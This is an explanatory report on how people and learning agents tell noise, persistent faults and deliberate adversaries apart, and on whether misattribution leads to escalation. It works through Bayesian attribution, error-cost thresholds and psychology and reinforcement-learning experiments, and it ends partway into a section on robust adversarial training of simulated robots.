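# How agents attribute interference to noise, faults or adversaries, and whether mistakes lead to escalation

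## What does it mean to blame a disturbance on chance, a fault or an adversary?

When events differ from what an agent (a person, a firm or a computer program) expected, the agent has to work out why before it can respond sensibly. Psychologists call this inference attribution. Chance, malfunction and deliberate attack call for different responses, yet they can look identical to the agent. Researchers in psychology, game theory and machine learning have studied the problem, partly because they worry that mistakes could lead to conflict. An agent that mistakes an accident for an attack may retaliate, and the other side, knowing of no attack, may see the retaliation as unprovoked.

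Suppose a supplier expects a customer's payment on the first of each month. One month it does not arrive, and the supplier cannot tell why from its bank balance. The banking network may have dropped the transfer, in which case next month's will probably go through. The customer's accounts software may hold an old account number, in which case every payment will fail until somebody corrects the number. Or the customer may have decided not to pay, hoping that the supplier will not notice or sue.

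A *disturbance*, such as the missing payment, is an unexpected change in what an agent observes, what its actions do or what reward it gets, whatever the cause. *Noise* is random, unintended variation that does not persist, like the dropped transfer. A *fault* is an unintended malfunction or misunderstanding that persists until somebody fixes it, such as the old account number or a customer's honest belief that the invoice is due on the fifteenth. An *adversary* is an actor that causes disturbances to harm the agent or gain at its expense. A supplier who blames an adversary for noise or a fault raises a *false alarm*, and one who blames real cheating on noise or a fault makes a *miss*.

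*Retaliation* is a harmful response to a perceived harmful act, and it need not be more severe than that act. *Escalation* is a series of countermeasures that grow in severity or cost, taken by one agent or by several in turn, such as a stern letter, then a halt to deliveries, then a lawsuit and a countersuit. Either can happen without the other. A supplier that withholds one delivery for each missed payment retaliates without escalating. If it instead keeps adding more expensive checks to its own bookkeeping, it is escalating, but this isn't retaliation because the checks harm no one.

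Blame in the strict sense means more than finding the cause. Malle, Guglielmo and Monroe (2012), in *Moral, Cognitive, and Social*, treat it as a moral judgment that depends on concepts such as agent, intentionality and obligation, so nobody really blames a banking network. In a review of research on how people explain behaviour, Gilbert and Malone (1995) imagine two nephews who break two equally expensive vases, and their aunt cares about why each of them did it. According to Cushman (2015), one of the oldest and most reliable findings in moral psychology is that people judge intentional harm to be worse than accidental harm. These judgments make it plausible that a mistake about intent could start a fight, but they do not establish it, because people can judge an act harshly without taking countermeasures.

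### What a learning agent can represent

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error which actions bring reward. The simplest version keeps an estimate of each action's value and, after every outcome, moves that estimate a fixed fraction of the way towards the reward received. This fraction is called the learning rate. If the learning rate is 0.2 and an action valued at 10 brings no reward, the estimate falls to 8, whether the cause was a glitch, a broken part or a thief.

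More sophisticated agents have a model of their surroundings, and the standard one is the Markov decision process (MDP). An MDP specifies the possible states of the world, the actions available to the agent, the rewards, and the probability of each next state given the current state and the chosen action. The agent in an MDP can fully observe the current state. If the state is hidden and the agent receives only observations whose probabilities depend on it, the model is a partially observable MDP (POMDP). The agent then keeps a belief, which is a probability for each possible hidden state, and updates it as observations arrive.

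The choice between these models can determine whether an agent can attribute a disturbance to a cause at all. *Intention Inference Under Execution Noise* (Mahadew and Shock, 2026) studies repeated games with execution noise, which randomly flips the action a player intends into a different one. The usual MDP for such a game takes the executed actions as its states, so an agent using it can record that the other player defected but not that the player meant to cooperate. The paper proposes a POMDP in which the intention is the hidden state and the executed action is a noisy observation of it. The supplier's case is similar. A program whose only states are "paid" and "unpaid" may learn that unpaid months tend to follow unpaid months, but it cannot attribute a missed payment to a wrong account number, because its designer included no variable for that cause.

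### Attribution as Bayesian inference

Once an agent has a list of possible causes, Bayes' rule fixes how it should divide its belief among them. Each cause starts with a prior probability. The agent multiplies that prior by the likelihood, which is the probability that this cause would produce what the agent has just observed, and then rescales the results so that they add up to one:

P(cause | disturbance) = P(cause) × P(disturbance | cause) ÷ the sum of the same product over all causes

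Suppose the supplier considers only noise and an adversary as causes. The adversary has a prior of 1% and would make a payment vanish 90% of the time, while noise makes one vanish 5% of the time. After one missing payment, the product for the adversary is 0.01 × 0.9 = 0.009 and for noise it is 0.99 × 0.05 = 0.0495. The probability of an adversary rises from 1% to 0.009 ÷ 0.0585, or about 15%, so noise is still much more likely. After a second missing payment, the products are 0.01 × 0.9² = 0.0081 and 0.99 × 0.05² = 0.002475, and the probability of an adversary is about 77%. Each missing payment multiplies the odds of an adversary by 18, the ratio of 90% to 5%, so suspicion grows quickly when the only alternative is a cause that rarely produces two losses in a row.

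We can now add the wrong account number as a third explanation. We assume this persistent fault has a prior of 5%, which leaves 94% for noise, and that the fault loses payments 90% of the time, as the adversary does.

| Causes considered | Cause | Before any loss | After one loss | After two losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise and adversary | Adversary | 1% | 15% | 77% |
| | Noise | 99% | 85% | 23% |
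| Noise, fault and adversary | Adversary | 1% | 9% | 16% |
| | Fault | 5% | 45% | 79% |
| | Noise | 94% | 47% | 5% |

The evidence is the same, and so are the adversary's prior and likelihood, yet after two losses the adversary's probability is about 16% instead of 77%, because most of the probability that noise lost went to the fault. The supplier with the shorter list correctly ruled out noise, then assigned the remaining probability to the only other cause on its list. A missing hypothesis can therefore produce a false alarm even when every calculation is right.

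More of the same evidence will not repair it either. The fault and the adversary lose payments at the same rate, so their odds stay at five to one however many payments vanish, and the adversary's probability can never rise above one in six. To tell them apart the supplier needs an observation that the two causes predict differently. It might ask the customer to pay the third invoice by another route that bypasses the old account number. If a fault would now lose that payment only 5% of the time and an adversary would still withhold it 90% of the time, a third loss lifts the adversary to about 77%, while a payment that arrives drops it to about 2%. One well-chosen test does more than a long record of losses. (A clever adversary would of course pay that third invoice, which is one reason why adversaries are harder to model than broken software.)

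### Why a countermeasure does not reveal a belief

A probability is not yet a decision. Let p be the probability that an adversary caused the disturbance. Let C_false be the cost of responding to an attack that never happened, and C_miss the cost of failing to respond to a real one, each counted as the loss compared with the right choice in the same circumstances. An agent that takes the countermeasure risks an expected cost of (1 − p) × C_false. An agent that holds back risks p × C_miss. The countermeasure is the cheaper option when p × C_miss is greater than (1 − p) × C_false, which rearranges to

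p > C_false ÷ (C_false + C_miss)

When the two errors are equally harmful, the agent should act once an attack is more likely than not. When a miss is nine times as harmful as a false alarm, it should act once the probability of an attack exceeds 10%. *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) derives the general form of this threshold for programs that sort cases into two classes, and points out that a bank can be right to refuse a large card payment that is most likely legitimate. In the paper's example, refusing a fraudulent payment is worth $20 to the bank, refusing a legitimate one costs it $20, approving a fraudulent one loses the whole amount, and approving a legitimate one earns 2%. For a payment of $1,000, a false alarm therefore costs the bank $40 compared with the correct decision and a miss costs it $1,020, so it should refuse whenever the probability of fraud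 exceeds about 3.8%. For a payment of $20 the threshold is about 34%, so a 10% chance of fraud justifies refusing the larger payment but not the smaller one.

*The Subtleties of Error Management* (McKay and Efferson, 2010) reaches an equivalent rule, with a threshold of 1 ÷ (1 + z), where z is how many times worse one error is than the other. The threshold falls fastest when z is small, halving from 50% to 25% as z rises from 1 to 3. The paper's running example is George Clooney in a singles bar. Suppose a missed opportunity is so much worse than a slap that he needs only a 1% chance of success to approach a woman, and he knows that 2% of women would welcome him. He then approaches everybody and gets slapped 98% of the time, which makes him look deluded even though his beliefs are accurate.

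The supplier in the earlier example puts the probability of an adversary at 16%. If a miss would do ten times as much harm as a false alarm, the threshold for halting deliveries is about 9%, so halting is better than continuing even though the supplier thinks a clerical fault is five times as likely as theft. A telephone call would usually be better than either, but the rule compares only those two options. If the cause turns out to be a wrong account number, the precaution was unnecessary, but the supplier still judged correctly that a fault was more likely. An outsider who sees the halt and later learns of the wrong number may wrongly conclude that the supplier mistook a fault for an attack.

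This matters for all the evidence about escalation, because countermeasures are easier to observe than the beliefs behind them. McKay and Efferson show that a strong tendency to avoid one error can come from a higher estimate of the danger, a higher estimate of the harm the error would do, more confidence that the two errors differ in harm at all, or any of infinitely many mixtures of these. Efferson, McKay and Fehr (2020), in *The evolution of distorted beliefs vs. mistaken choices under asymmetric error costs*, later ran an experiment that varied incentives and beliefs separately. When one error had worse consequences than the other, people tended towards the less serious one. A prime meant to trigger "hyperactive agency detection", a supposed evolved readiness to see agents behind events, had no detectable effect on their choices. This null result is weak evidence against such a readiness,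 since the prime may have failed to change people's beliefs. The effect of unequal consequences is the firmer finding, and it is enough to make inferring beliefs from behaviour look risky.

### Attribution theory and the fundamental attribution error

The psychological study of attribution goes back to the Austrian psychologist Fritz Heider. In a 1944 study, Heider and Marianne Simmel showed people a film of moving geometric shapes, and nearly all the viewers described the shapes as agents that loved, fought and bullied. Heider had planned the film with the big triangle as a bully and the two smaller shapes as a couple, so the viewers may just have understood the story he was telling them. For this reason, Malle and Ickes (2000), in *Fritz Heider*, are more cautious about the usual conclusion that people project intentions onto anything that moves.

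Heider's 1958 book, *The Psychology of Interpersonal Relations*, distinguished personal causality, where someone causes an effect intentionally, from impersonal causality, which covers everything unintentional. This is almost the same as the distinction between an adversary and noise or faults. Malle and Ickes say that from 1967 onwards, Harold Kelley and others recast Heider's distinction as one between causes in the person and causes in the situation, and their models no longer included intention.

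Kelley proposed that people look for whatever varies together with the effect. The supplier would ask whether other customers' payments fail too, whether this customer fails to pay other suppliers, and whether the failure recurs month after month. These questions are good for identifying a failure of the whole banking network, but much worse for separating a fault from an adversary. The three answers are the same whether the customer has the wrong number for this one supplier or has chosen to cheat only this supplier. Tracing the failure to a person doesn't separate them either, because a clumsy clerk is a cause in the person but not an adversary.

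The *fundamental attribution error* comes from the person-and-situation tradition. Lee Ross (1977) gave this name to the tendency to explain other people's behaviour by their character and to give too little weight to their circumstances. In the classic demonstration, Edward Jones and Victor Harris (1967) had students read an essay for or against Fidel Castro. Even when the experimenters told them that an instructor had assigned the position, the students thought that the writer held it to some degree. Psychologists also call this pattern the correspondence bias, and many experiments have replicated it.

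It is less clear whether this is an error. *Reconsidering the "Bias" in "The Correspondence Bias"* (Walker, Smith and Vul, 2022) argues that calling it one wrongly assumes that an instruction fully determines what people write. When one researcher told students to write in favour of a controversial school policy, fewer than 70% complied. If half of a class supports Castro, and all of the supporters and 70% of the others write a pro-Castro essay when told to, then supporters write 0.5 ÷ (0.5 + 0.35), or about 59%, of those essays. A reader who leans slightly towards thinking that the writer supports Castro has therefore reasoned correctly. Walker and colleagues also cite an earlier replication by Morris and Larrick, who asked participants to estimate such probabilities and found that their judgments fitted their estimates. In an opposite result from 1982, which they also cite, people who already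 knew the person's attitude gave too much weight to the situation, which is hard to reconcile with the view that people are built to overlook situations.

The argument seems right as far as it goes. By its standard, calling any attribution mistaken requires knowing what the agent had observed, which causes it could consider and how probable each was beforehand. Showing that the agent suspected an adversary when there was none is not enough. The fundamental attribution error concerns character and is not the same as a tendency to see enemies. A reader can overrate how much a writer admires Castro without thinking that the writer means anybody harm.

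### What would show that misattribution causes escalation

Suppose suppliers who suspect their customers of cheating also sue more often. The suspicion may lead to the lawsuits, or a lawsuit may make a supplier suspicious. Suspicious suppliers may also have lost more money, may really have had dishonest customers, or may be quarrelsome people who tend both to suspect and to sue.

An experiment can exclude these alternatives if it varies the true cause of a disturbance, or what the agent believes about the cause, while keeping the size of the disturbance the same. Otherwise, a stronger response to attacks might only be a response to bigger losses. The consequences of the two errors must also stay fixed, because they affect the threshold for acting. The experimenter has to measure belief separately from the countermeasure and follow the response over several rounds, because a single reply can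 show retaliation but not escalation. It also helps to have a comparison group that knows the true cause. If agents who know that a loss was accidental escalate just as fast as agents who believe it was an attack, misattribution is not causing the escalation.

Much of the human evidence falls short of this. *Rumination Mediates the Relation of Hostile Attribution to Psychological Maladjustment* (2025) cites a meta-analysis of 219 effect sizes on children, which found that those who habitually read hostile intent into ambiguous provocations tended to be more aggressive. The average effect was small to moderate (d = 0.33, about a third of a standard deviation). The paper also cites a diary study in which children were more aggressive in the weeks when they attributed more hostility to others. Both results are correlations, and aggressive children probably meet more real hostility than peaceful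 ones.

In *The rational use of causal inference to guide reinforcement learning*, Cohen, Nussenbaum and colleagues (2020) varied the true cause of outcomes. Ninety participants aged 7 to 25 chose between two gold mines in territories where a hidden agent sometimes interfered: a robber who swapped gold for rocks, a millionaire who added gold, or a sheriff who left either at random. After each outcome, participants said whether the hidden agent had caused it. At every age, they attributed rocks to the agent most often in the robber's territory and rarely in the millionaire's. Adults' choices fitted a learning model that gives less weight to outcomes the agent probably caused, while the choices of children under 13 fitted a model that learns equally from every outcome. The children knew about the robber but did not use that knowledge when choosing, so even a correct attribution need not affect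 behaviour. Participants had no way to retaliate, so the study does not show whether mistaken attributions lead to escalation.

The other approach is to change the belief directly. AlMoghrabi, Franken and colleagues (2021), in *CBM-I Training and Its Effect on Interpretations of Intent*, randomly assigned 120 university students to three groups of 40. All of them saw pictures of one person harming another with unclear intent. Over 40 trials, one group completed sentences that made the harm accidental, another completed sentences that made it deliberate, and a control group completed sentences unrelated to intent. Compared with the control training, the benign training shifted students' judgments of intent in new pictures but not their self-reported aggression. Some earlier studies with similar training had found less anger and aggression afterwards, so the result may reflect the single short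 session, or a questionnaire that asked students how they would react to a stranger who spills coffee over their notes. The hostile training is most relevant to false alarms, but it moved judgments of intent no further than the control training did, so the experiment could not test how extra suspicion affects aggression.

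## How does a learner tell noise from change and from a hidden agent?

When a customer pays late, a supplier has to decide how far to revise its forecast for the next payment, whether or not it suspects cheating. The simple learning rule moves the forecast a fixed fraction of the way towards the latest outcome, but no single fraction suits every cause. *Humans adapt rationally to approximate estimates of uncertainty* (Pulcu and Browning, 2025) gives the example of a drive to work that takes longer than usual. The same delay could come from a broken-down lorry, in which case the driver should take the same road tomorrow, or from new roadworks, in which case the driver should think about another route.

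Researchers describe such situations with two quantities. *Stochasticity* is random scatter around a stable value, like delays from lorries breaking down. *Volatility* is change in the value itself, like a road that has become slower. Noise adds to stochasticity, while a new fault or an adversary who starts cheating and keeps at it changes the value. A learner who can tell the two apart therefore knows whether a disturbance is likely to last, but not whether anybody intended it.

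### How far one outcome should move an estimate

The standard way to set the learning rate is the Kalman filter, a statistical rule for tracking a hidden value that drifts while every observation of it contains random error. When both the drift and the error follow bell curves of known width, no other rule predicts better on average. The learner holds an estimate m of the hidden value and a variance w, which measures how uncertain that estimate is. Volatility v is the variance of the real change from one round to the next, and stochasticity s is the variance of the noise in each observation. As Piray and Daw (2021), in *A model for learning based on the joint estimation of stochasticity*, set it out, the learner takes four steps after each outcome o:

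1. Prediction error = o − m
2. Learning rate K = (w + v) ÷ (w + v + s)
3. New estimate = m + K × prediction error
4. New w = (1 − K) × (w + v)

Just before an outcome arrives, the learner's uncertainty about the hidden value is w + v, where w is the uncertainty left from last time and v is the uncertainty added by the value's own movement. K is this uncertainty as a share of the total, which also includes noise. More volatility pushes K towards 1 because it makes old information outdated, while more stochasticity pushes K towards 0 because it makes each new outcome less informative.

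If v and s stay constant, w eventually settles at a level where each observation removes exactly as much uncertainty as the drift adds, so K × (w + v) = v. Rearranging the second step gives (1 − K) × (w + v) = K × s. Dividing the first equation by the second eliminates w and leaves

K² ÷ (1 − K) = v ÷ s

The learning rate K depends only on the ratio of real change, v, to noise, s, so it stays the same if both triple. With v = 1 and s = 2, K is 1/2, because K²/(1 − K) must equal v/s. With v = 1 and s = 6, K falls to 1/3. A supplier that expects payment four days late and gets it ten days late should therefore move its forecast to seven days in the first case and to six in the second.

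### Two explanations for the same surprise

The supplier has to estimate v and s from the payments, which is hard because an increase in either one makes the payments less predictable. Most earlier models treated one of the two as known. A 2021 model by the neuroscientists Piray and Daw estimates both at once. It keeps paired guesses about v and s (about a hundred pairs are enough), runs a Kalman filter for each pair, and gives more weight to the pairs under which the latest outcome was more probable. When noise accounts well for a surprising outcome, the model attributes less of it to change, and vice versa. Statisticians call this *explaining away*.

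A learner can use the order of outcomes to tell noise from change. Suppose one customer pays 2, 8, 8, 2, 8 and 2 days late over six months, and another pays 2, 2, 2, 8, 8 and 8 days late. The average and spread are the same, but the correlation between one month's figure and the next is −0.5 for the first customer and +0.5 for the second. Most people would guess that the second customer changed something in the fourth month, though six payments are too few to be sure, because pure noise reliably gives a correlation near zero only over a long record. *Computational processes of simultaneous learning of stochasticity and volatility in humans* (Piray and Daw, 2024) explains why order helps. The correlation is the covariance of successive outcomes divided by their variance. A real change carries over into the next outcome and so raises the covariance, while noise raises only the variance, which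 moves the correlation closer to zero.

A learner that ignores this clue can make large errors. Suppose a learner looks only at the size of the jump from each outcome to the next. The variance of these jumps is v + 2s, because each jump contains one step of real change and the noise of two observations. Suppose the learner is also blind to one of the two causes, meaning it holds that cause fixed at its starting value and uses the other to explain whatever it sees. The table shows the learning rates that follow from the formula above.

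| True v | True s | Variance of jumps | Correct K | K if blind to changes in noise (s held at 2) | K if blind to changes in volatility (v held at 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 5 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 6 | 13 | 0.33 | 0.84 | 0.33 |
| 9 | 2 | 13 | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.33 |

When noise rises from 2 to 6, the correct learning rate drops from 0.50 to 0.33. The learner that is blind to noise can only explain the bigger jumps by raising its estimate of volatility, which goes from 1 to 9. Its learning rate rises to 0.84, so it makes the largest revisions when single outcomes are least informative. The learner that is blind to volatility makes the opposite mistake in the last row, slowing its learning when the world is changing fast. A learner that lacks one of the two explanations therefore moves its learning rate in the wrong direction instead of just leaving it unchanged. Yet the order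 of outcomes makes the second and third rows easy to tell apart. The correlation between successive jumps is −0.46 in one and −0.15 in the other, because outcomes spring back after noise but not after real change.

These figures come from a deliberately crude learner, but Piray and Daw found the same reversal in simulations of their full model. When they disabled the part that estimates stochasticity, the learning rate rose with noise. When they disabled the part that estimates volatility, the learning rate fell as the hidden value became more volatile.

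Piray and Daw also used the model to explain some old results in animals. Rats that had learned to expect a moderate shock after a tone adapted faster to a stronger shock if a few tones had first come without any shock. But animals rewarded after a cue only half of the time are slower to give up when the rewards stop than animals rewarded every time. Surprise seems to speed up learning in the first case and slow it down in the second. The model reconciles the two results by treating a sudden exception after a stable period as a sign of change, and a cue that was unreliable from the start as noisy. Rats with damage to the central nucleus of the amygdala, a structure deep in the brain, may be blind to volatility. Healthy rats learned faster after an abrupt change in their training, but damaged rats learned more slowly after such a change than damaged rats whose training had stayed the same.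 Piray and Daw fitted these explanations to results that were already known, and they accept that many of the results may have other explanations.

### Do people tell noise from change?

In Piray and Daw's 2024 study, 223 participants played an online game that tested whether people can do this. An invisible bird dropped bags of coins, and the player moved a bucket to catch the next one. The bird drifted from one trial to the next (volatility), and wind blew the bags off course (stochasticity). The experimenters explained both sources of variation but did not say how strong either was. Each participant played with a different bird and weather for each of the four combinations of low or high variance in the bird's movement (4 or 49) and in the wind (16 or 64). For somebody who knew these variances, the formula gives ideal learning rates of 0.39 in light wind and 0.22 in strong wind when the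 bird moves little, and of 0.79 and 0.57 when it moves a lot.

In this game, each move shows the player's learning rate. If a bag lands ten steps from the bucket and the player moves the bucket four steps towards it, the rate on that trial is 0.4. On average, players correctly used a higher learning rate when the bird was more changeable and a lower one when the wind was stronger. But almost 30% of individuals raised their rate when the wind grew stronger, and 35% lowered it when the bird became more changeable. Players also tended to move the bucket too far, especially when the bird was moving little.

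In *Dissociating volatility and stochasticity reveals transdiagnostic computational signatures of psychopathology*, Fang and Piray (2026) repeated the bird game with 2,532 people and asked whether those who adjusted their learning rate in the wrong direction had anything in common. The average results matched the earlier ones. Fang and Piray then defined three groups using cut-offs from an earlier sample of 643 people. The 526 "intact" players responded to both kinds of uncertainty in the right direction and more strongly than the earlier sample's average. The 349 "stochasticity-blind" players responded properly to volatility but raised their learning rate in strong wind. The 315 "volatility-blind" players responded properly to wind but lowered their learning rate when the bird became more changeable. More than half of the sample fitted none of these groups.

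Participants also completed questionnaires about psychiatric symptoms, which the researchers condensed into two scores. The first mainly reflected anxiety and depression, and the second mainly gambling, with smaller contributions from problem gaming, compulsive buying and alcohol use. Piray and Daw had suggested in 2021 that anxious people mistake chance for change, and the new study gave this some support, since the stochasticity-blind group scored highest on anxiety and depression. The volatility-blind group scored highest on the gambling factor, which would make sense if some gamblers keep blaming losses on bad luck after the odds have worsened.

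The links are weak, though. The two blind groups differed from each other on both scores, but the difference in anxiety and depression across all three groups was not statistically significant (p = 0.071). In the whole sample, people with higher anxiety and depression scores had higher learning rates overall, a relationship equivalent to a correlation of about 0.07. If anxious people were specifically bad at recognising noise, their response to stochasticity should have differed from other people's, but it did not. Higher gambling scores were associated with a weaker response to volatility, but this relationship was similarly small.

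In a second experiment, 723 of the same people played two simpler games. In one they looked for a sea lion's treasure, and in the other they avoided a turtle whose side of the beach had stinging jellyfish. The animal's sudden switches created volatility, and waves that moved the treasure or the jellyfish created stochasticity. People again adjusted their learning in the right directions on average, and those with higher gambling scores again tended to respond less to volatility. In the jellyfish game, more anxious and depressed people slowed their learning less when the waves were strong. The original idea predicts this, but it was one significant result among many tests, and Fang and Piray advise caution about it.

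Another problem with calling these people blind to a cause is that the researchers never asked them why they thought a bag had landed where it did. They inferred the mistaken attribution from how people moved a bucket, and a person might overreact to wind for other reasons, such as boredom or a belief that chasing the last bag is a good strategy. Fang and Piray tried to exclude plain inattention by requiring a correct response to the other source of uncertainty, which helps. They leave to later work whether a person would fall into the same group again a month later.

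Other experiments suggest that people in general are less good at telling noise from change. Pulcu and Browning had 70 people choose repeatedly between two shapes that brought wins and losses of up to £1. In volatile blocks, the average amount attached to a shape switched between a low and a high range every 9 to 15 trials. In noisy blocks, the amounts scattered with a standard deviation of 35 pence instead of 5. The researchers chose these figures so that noise and change would produce similar ranges of outcomes, and participants could tell them apart only by the order of events. Participants learned faster when volatility was high, but they did not reliably learn more slowly when noise was high. In the blocks with low volatility, more noise made them learn faster.

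Pulcu and Browning tested whether these people were blind to noise, using a statistical model that estimates both noise and volatility. When they removed the model's ability to track noise, it increased its learning rate in noisy blocks much more consistently than people did. A version that kept both estimates but recorded them on a coarse scale, especially the estimate of noise, matched people better. It often misclassified noisy periods as volatile. The researchers had set the coarseness using the same choices they wanted to explain, so a good match was partly guaranteed. As a separate check, they measured participants' pupils, which should widen when outcomes deserve more weight. Pupil size followed the coarse model's noise estimates better than the accurate model's. People may therefore have a concept of noise and reason sensibly, but from poor measurements.

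McCoy and Lawson (2025), in *The relationship between anxious traits and learning about changes in stochasticity*, also found that noise and volatility interfere with each other. In two experiments, with 80 and then 160 people, players chose between two cups, one of which hid a coin more often. The better cup switched either three or seven times in a block. More frequent switching (higher volatility) raised learning rates only when noise was low. In the first experiment, noise made players with higher anxiety more likely to change cups after a loss. In the second, anxiety instead affected how often players stayed with a cup after a win, and this effect depended on noise and volatility together.

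Instructions may explain part of the disagreement. Players of the bird game knew from the start that the bird moved and the wind blew, and they had to pass a quiz on this. Pulcu and Browning told participants that the better option could change, but didn't describe the kinds of uncertainty. People may do better when they have already been told the right causes to consider, which would fit the supplier's problem with the wrong account number, but this is a guess because the tasks also differ in other ways. Without that help, people seem to mistake noise for change often. This error may matter more for false alarms, since a person who thinks that something has changed has a reason to look for whoever changed it. None of these experiments tested whether people go on to do so.

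### When somebody may be interfering

An adversary can interfere without producing a lasting change. A thief who strikes on randomly chosen days leaves no more correlation between one day and the next than bad luck does, so a learner who considers only noise and change will mistake the thief for noise. The losses are unusual in that they all go in one direction, but so do the losses from a machine that occasionally jams. Recognising a hidden agent usually takes some outside knowledge about who is around and what they want.

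*Causal Inference About Good and Bad Outcomes* (Dorfman, Bhui and colleagues, 2019) reports an experiment that gave people this knowledge and measured how they used it. The researchers ran it with 80 people and then with 255. Participants in an imaginary Wild West chose between two gold mines, one better than the other, while a hidden agent sometimes interfered with the result. They learned less from bad outcomes when the agent was one who caused them, and less from good outcomes when the agent was one who caused those. Psychologists had often treated unequal learning from good and bad news as a fixed bias, but the researchers could reverse it by changing the story about who was interfering.

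The rule that explains this result adds one term to the ordinary update. In Dorfman, Tomov and colleagues, in *Causal Inference Gates Corticostriatal Learning* (2021), it has the form

new value = old value + learning rate × (reward − old value) × q

where q is the probability that the hidden agent did *not* interfere, which the learner works out with Bayes' rule. If the agent certainly caused the outcome, q is 0 and the learner ignores the outcome, because it contains no information about the mine. If the agent cannot have caused it, q is 1 and the rule is the ordinary one. Gold in a robber's territory always counts in full, since robbers do not leave gold.

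An example shows how much difference q makes. Cohen and colleagues used one mine that produced gold 80% of the time and another that produced it 20% of the time, and their robber replaced the gold with rocks on 30% of trials. Take a learner who already has these values right, counts gold as 1 and rocks as 0, and uses a learning rate of 0.38. The learner digs at the good mine and finds rocks. The mine would produce rocks by itself 20% of the time, and the robber would produce them every time, so

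q = (0.7 × 0.2) ÷ (0.7 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 1) = 0.14 ÷ 0.44, or about 0.32

There is a 68% chance that the robber is responsible. Without discounting, the value of the mine falls from 0.80 to about 0.50 (0.80 − 0.38 × 0.80). With discounting, the drop is only 32% as large, so the value falls to 0.70. The next table continues the example through a run of bad luck.

| Rocks in a row | Value without discounting | Probability that the robber caused the latest rocks | Value with discounting |
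|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | – | 0.80 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 68% | 0.70 |
| 2 | 0.31 | 59% | 0.59 |
| 3 | 0.19 | 51% | 0.48 |

After three failed digs, the learner who takes every outcome at face value rates the good mine at 0.19, below the bad mine's 0.20, and has a reason to switch to the wrong mine. The learner who discounts failures still rates the good mine well above the point of switching. When the robber is around, the good mine yields rocks on 44% of trials, so any three digs there have roughly a one in twelve chance of all failing.

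Adults appear to learn in the second way. Dorfman and colleagues scanned the brains of 31 adults playing a game in which a bandit stole gold in some blocks and a tycoon left extra gold in others. They told participants that these agents would interfere on 30% of trials. The researchers compared three models of the participants' choices by the probability that each was the most common one in the population. This probability was 0.82 for a model that discounted outcomes according to how often each participant blamed the agent, 0.17 for a model that discounted by the true figure of 30%, and 0.001 for a model with four separate learning rates and no reasoning about causes. Activity in the upper part of the striatum, a brain region involved in learning from reward, followed the discounted prediction errors, while activity in the lower part followed the ordinary ones. The brain may therefore keep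 both kinds of error, although 31 people is a small sample for mapping them.

In the developmental version by Cohen and colleagues, the hidden agent was a robber, a millionaire or a sheriff, and participants knew which one was present but not how often it acted. Children blamed hidden agents more often than older participants did, but they did not discount the outcomes they blamed on them. Among those aged 7 to 12, the plain rule had a 0.98 probability of being the most common, with an average learning rate of 0.38, the figure used in the table. The children also did best in the millionaire's territory. The plain rule predicts this because the good mine rarely produces losses there, whereas in the robber's territory the losses he causes keep lowering the mine's learned value.

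Adolescents fell between children and adults. They discounted as adults did, but the best model for them estimated the rate of interference from experience as the game went on, while the best model for adults used the judgments adults reported. Cohen and colleagues mention other explanations for the children's results. The children may have been unsure who was responsible and so sensibly ignored their own answers, or they may have used their beliefs in a way that none of the seven models captured. The children's choices also varied more than adults' did, which makes any model harder to identify.

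In all of these gold-mining experiments the hidden agent existed, and discounting was right. Discounting does harm when there is no such agent. Suppose the good mine has run out and there is no robber, but the learner still believes that one strikes on 30% of trials. A learner without this belief would prefer the other mine after three loads of rocks. Extending the calculation in the table shows that the suspicious learner would need seven, because it puts some of the blame for the rocks on the robber. Cohen and Nussenbaum, in *The hidden agent of decision making*, a short article about the developmental study, describe a student who keeps failing quizzes and blames a harsh teacher. She may keep her study habits because she believes her grades are out of her control, but if the teacher is fair, those habits may be what she needs to change.

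Blaming a robber affects learning in much the same way as blaming bad luck, because in both cases the learner gives the loss less weight and carries on digging. The two beliefs should lead to different behaviour only when the learner can act against the robber, for example by hiring a guard or raiding the robber's camp. Participants had no such options, so neither the research on volatility nor the research on hidden agents measures escalation. But we can use this research to calculate the harm to the learner's own knowledge, which grows with the strength of the suspicion. In the example, the suspicious learner eventually gives up on the empty mine, because each load of rocks makes a poor mine more plausible and the robber's share of the blame shrinks from 68% to 59% and then 51%. A learner who is certain that a robber strikes every day has a q of 0 and never lowers the estimate.

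## What does it cost to assume an attack, or to assume noise?

A designer can train an agent as though an adversary were always choosing the most harmful disturbance available, so that the agent does not have to work out the cause of each disturbance as it happens. This approach, called robust reinforcement learning, protects the agent against missing a real attack, but the agent may treat ordinary noise as an attack for as long as it is in use.

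A *policy* is a rule that tells the agent what to do in each state, and its *return* is the total reward that it collects. Ordinary reinforcement learning looks for the policy π with the highest expected return:

max over π of E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …]

Here r₀ is the first reward, r₁ the second and so on, and γ is a number just below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. Robust reinforcement learning has a different objective, which *Enhancing Security in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a survey of attacks and defences, gives as

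max over π of ( min over δ in Δ of J(π, δ) )

where Δ is the set of disturbances that the designer allows, and J(π, δ) is the expected return of policy π under disturbance δ. The agent finds the worst disturbance for each policy and then picks the policy that does best under its own worst disturbance. The max–min formula contains no probability for the disturbances in Δ, so one that almost never happens counts as much as one that happens daily.

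Suppose a supplier's goods cost £60 and sell for £100. If it delivers on credit, it makes £40 when the customer pays and loses £60 when the payment never arrives. If it demands payment in advance, it can't lose the £60, but it has to offer a discount that cuts its profit to £25.

| Terms | Every payment arrives | Chance loses 5% of payments | An adversary withholds every payment |
|---|---|---|---|
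| Credit | £40 | £35 | −£60 |
| Payment in advance | £25 | £25 | £25 |

Under the max–min rule, the supplier considers only the last column and requires payment in advance. If the losses are random, this costs it £10 an order, more than a quarter of its profit. Credit is the better choice unless more than 15% of payments go missing.

The result depends heavily on Δ. If the designer lets the imaginary adversary withhold at most one payment in ten, credit makes £30 in the worst case and even the max–min rule selects it. The designer sets Δ according to how much interference they suspect, and in the basic method the agent's later observations don't change it.

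### What worst-case training costs a robot

Pinto, Davidson and colleagues (2017), in *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*, trained simulated robots against an adversary to prepare them for differences between the simulator and the world, not for real enemies. They reasoned that an error in the simulator acts like an extra force. Unexpected friction, for example, resembles something pushing against the robot's feet. They alternated between training two programs, one that moved the robot and another that pushed it and gained exactly the reward the first one lost.

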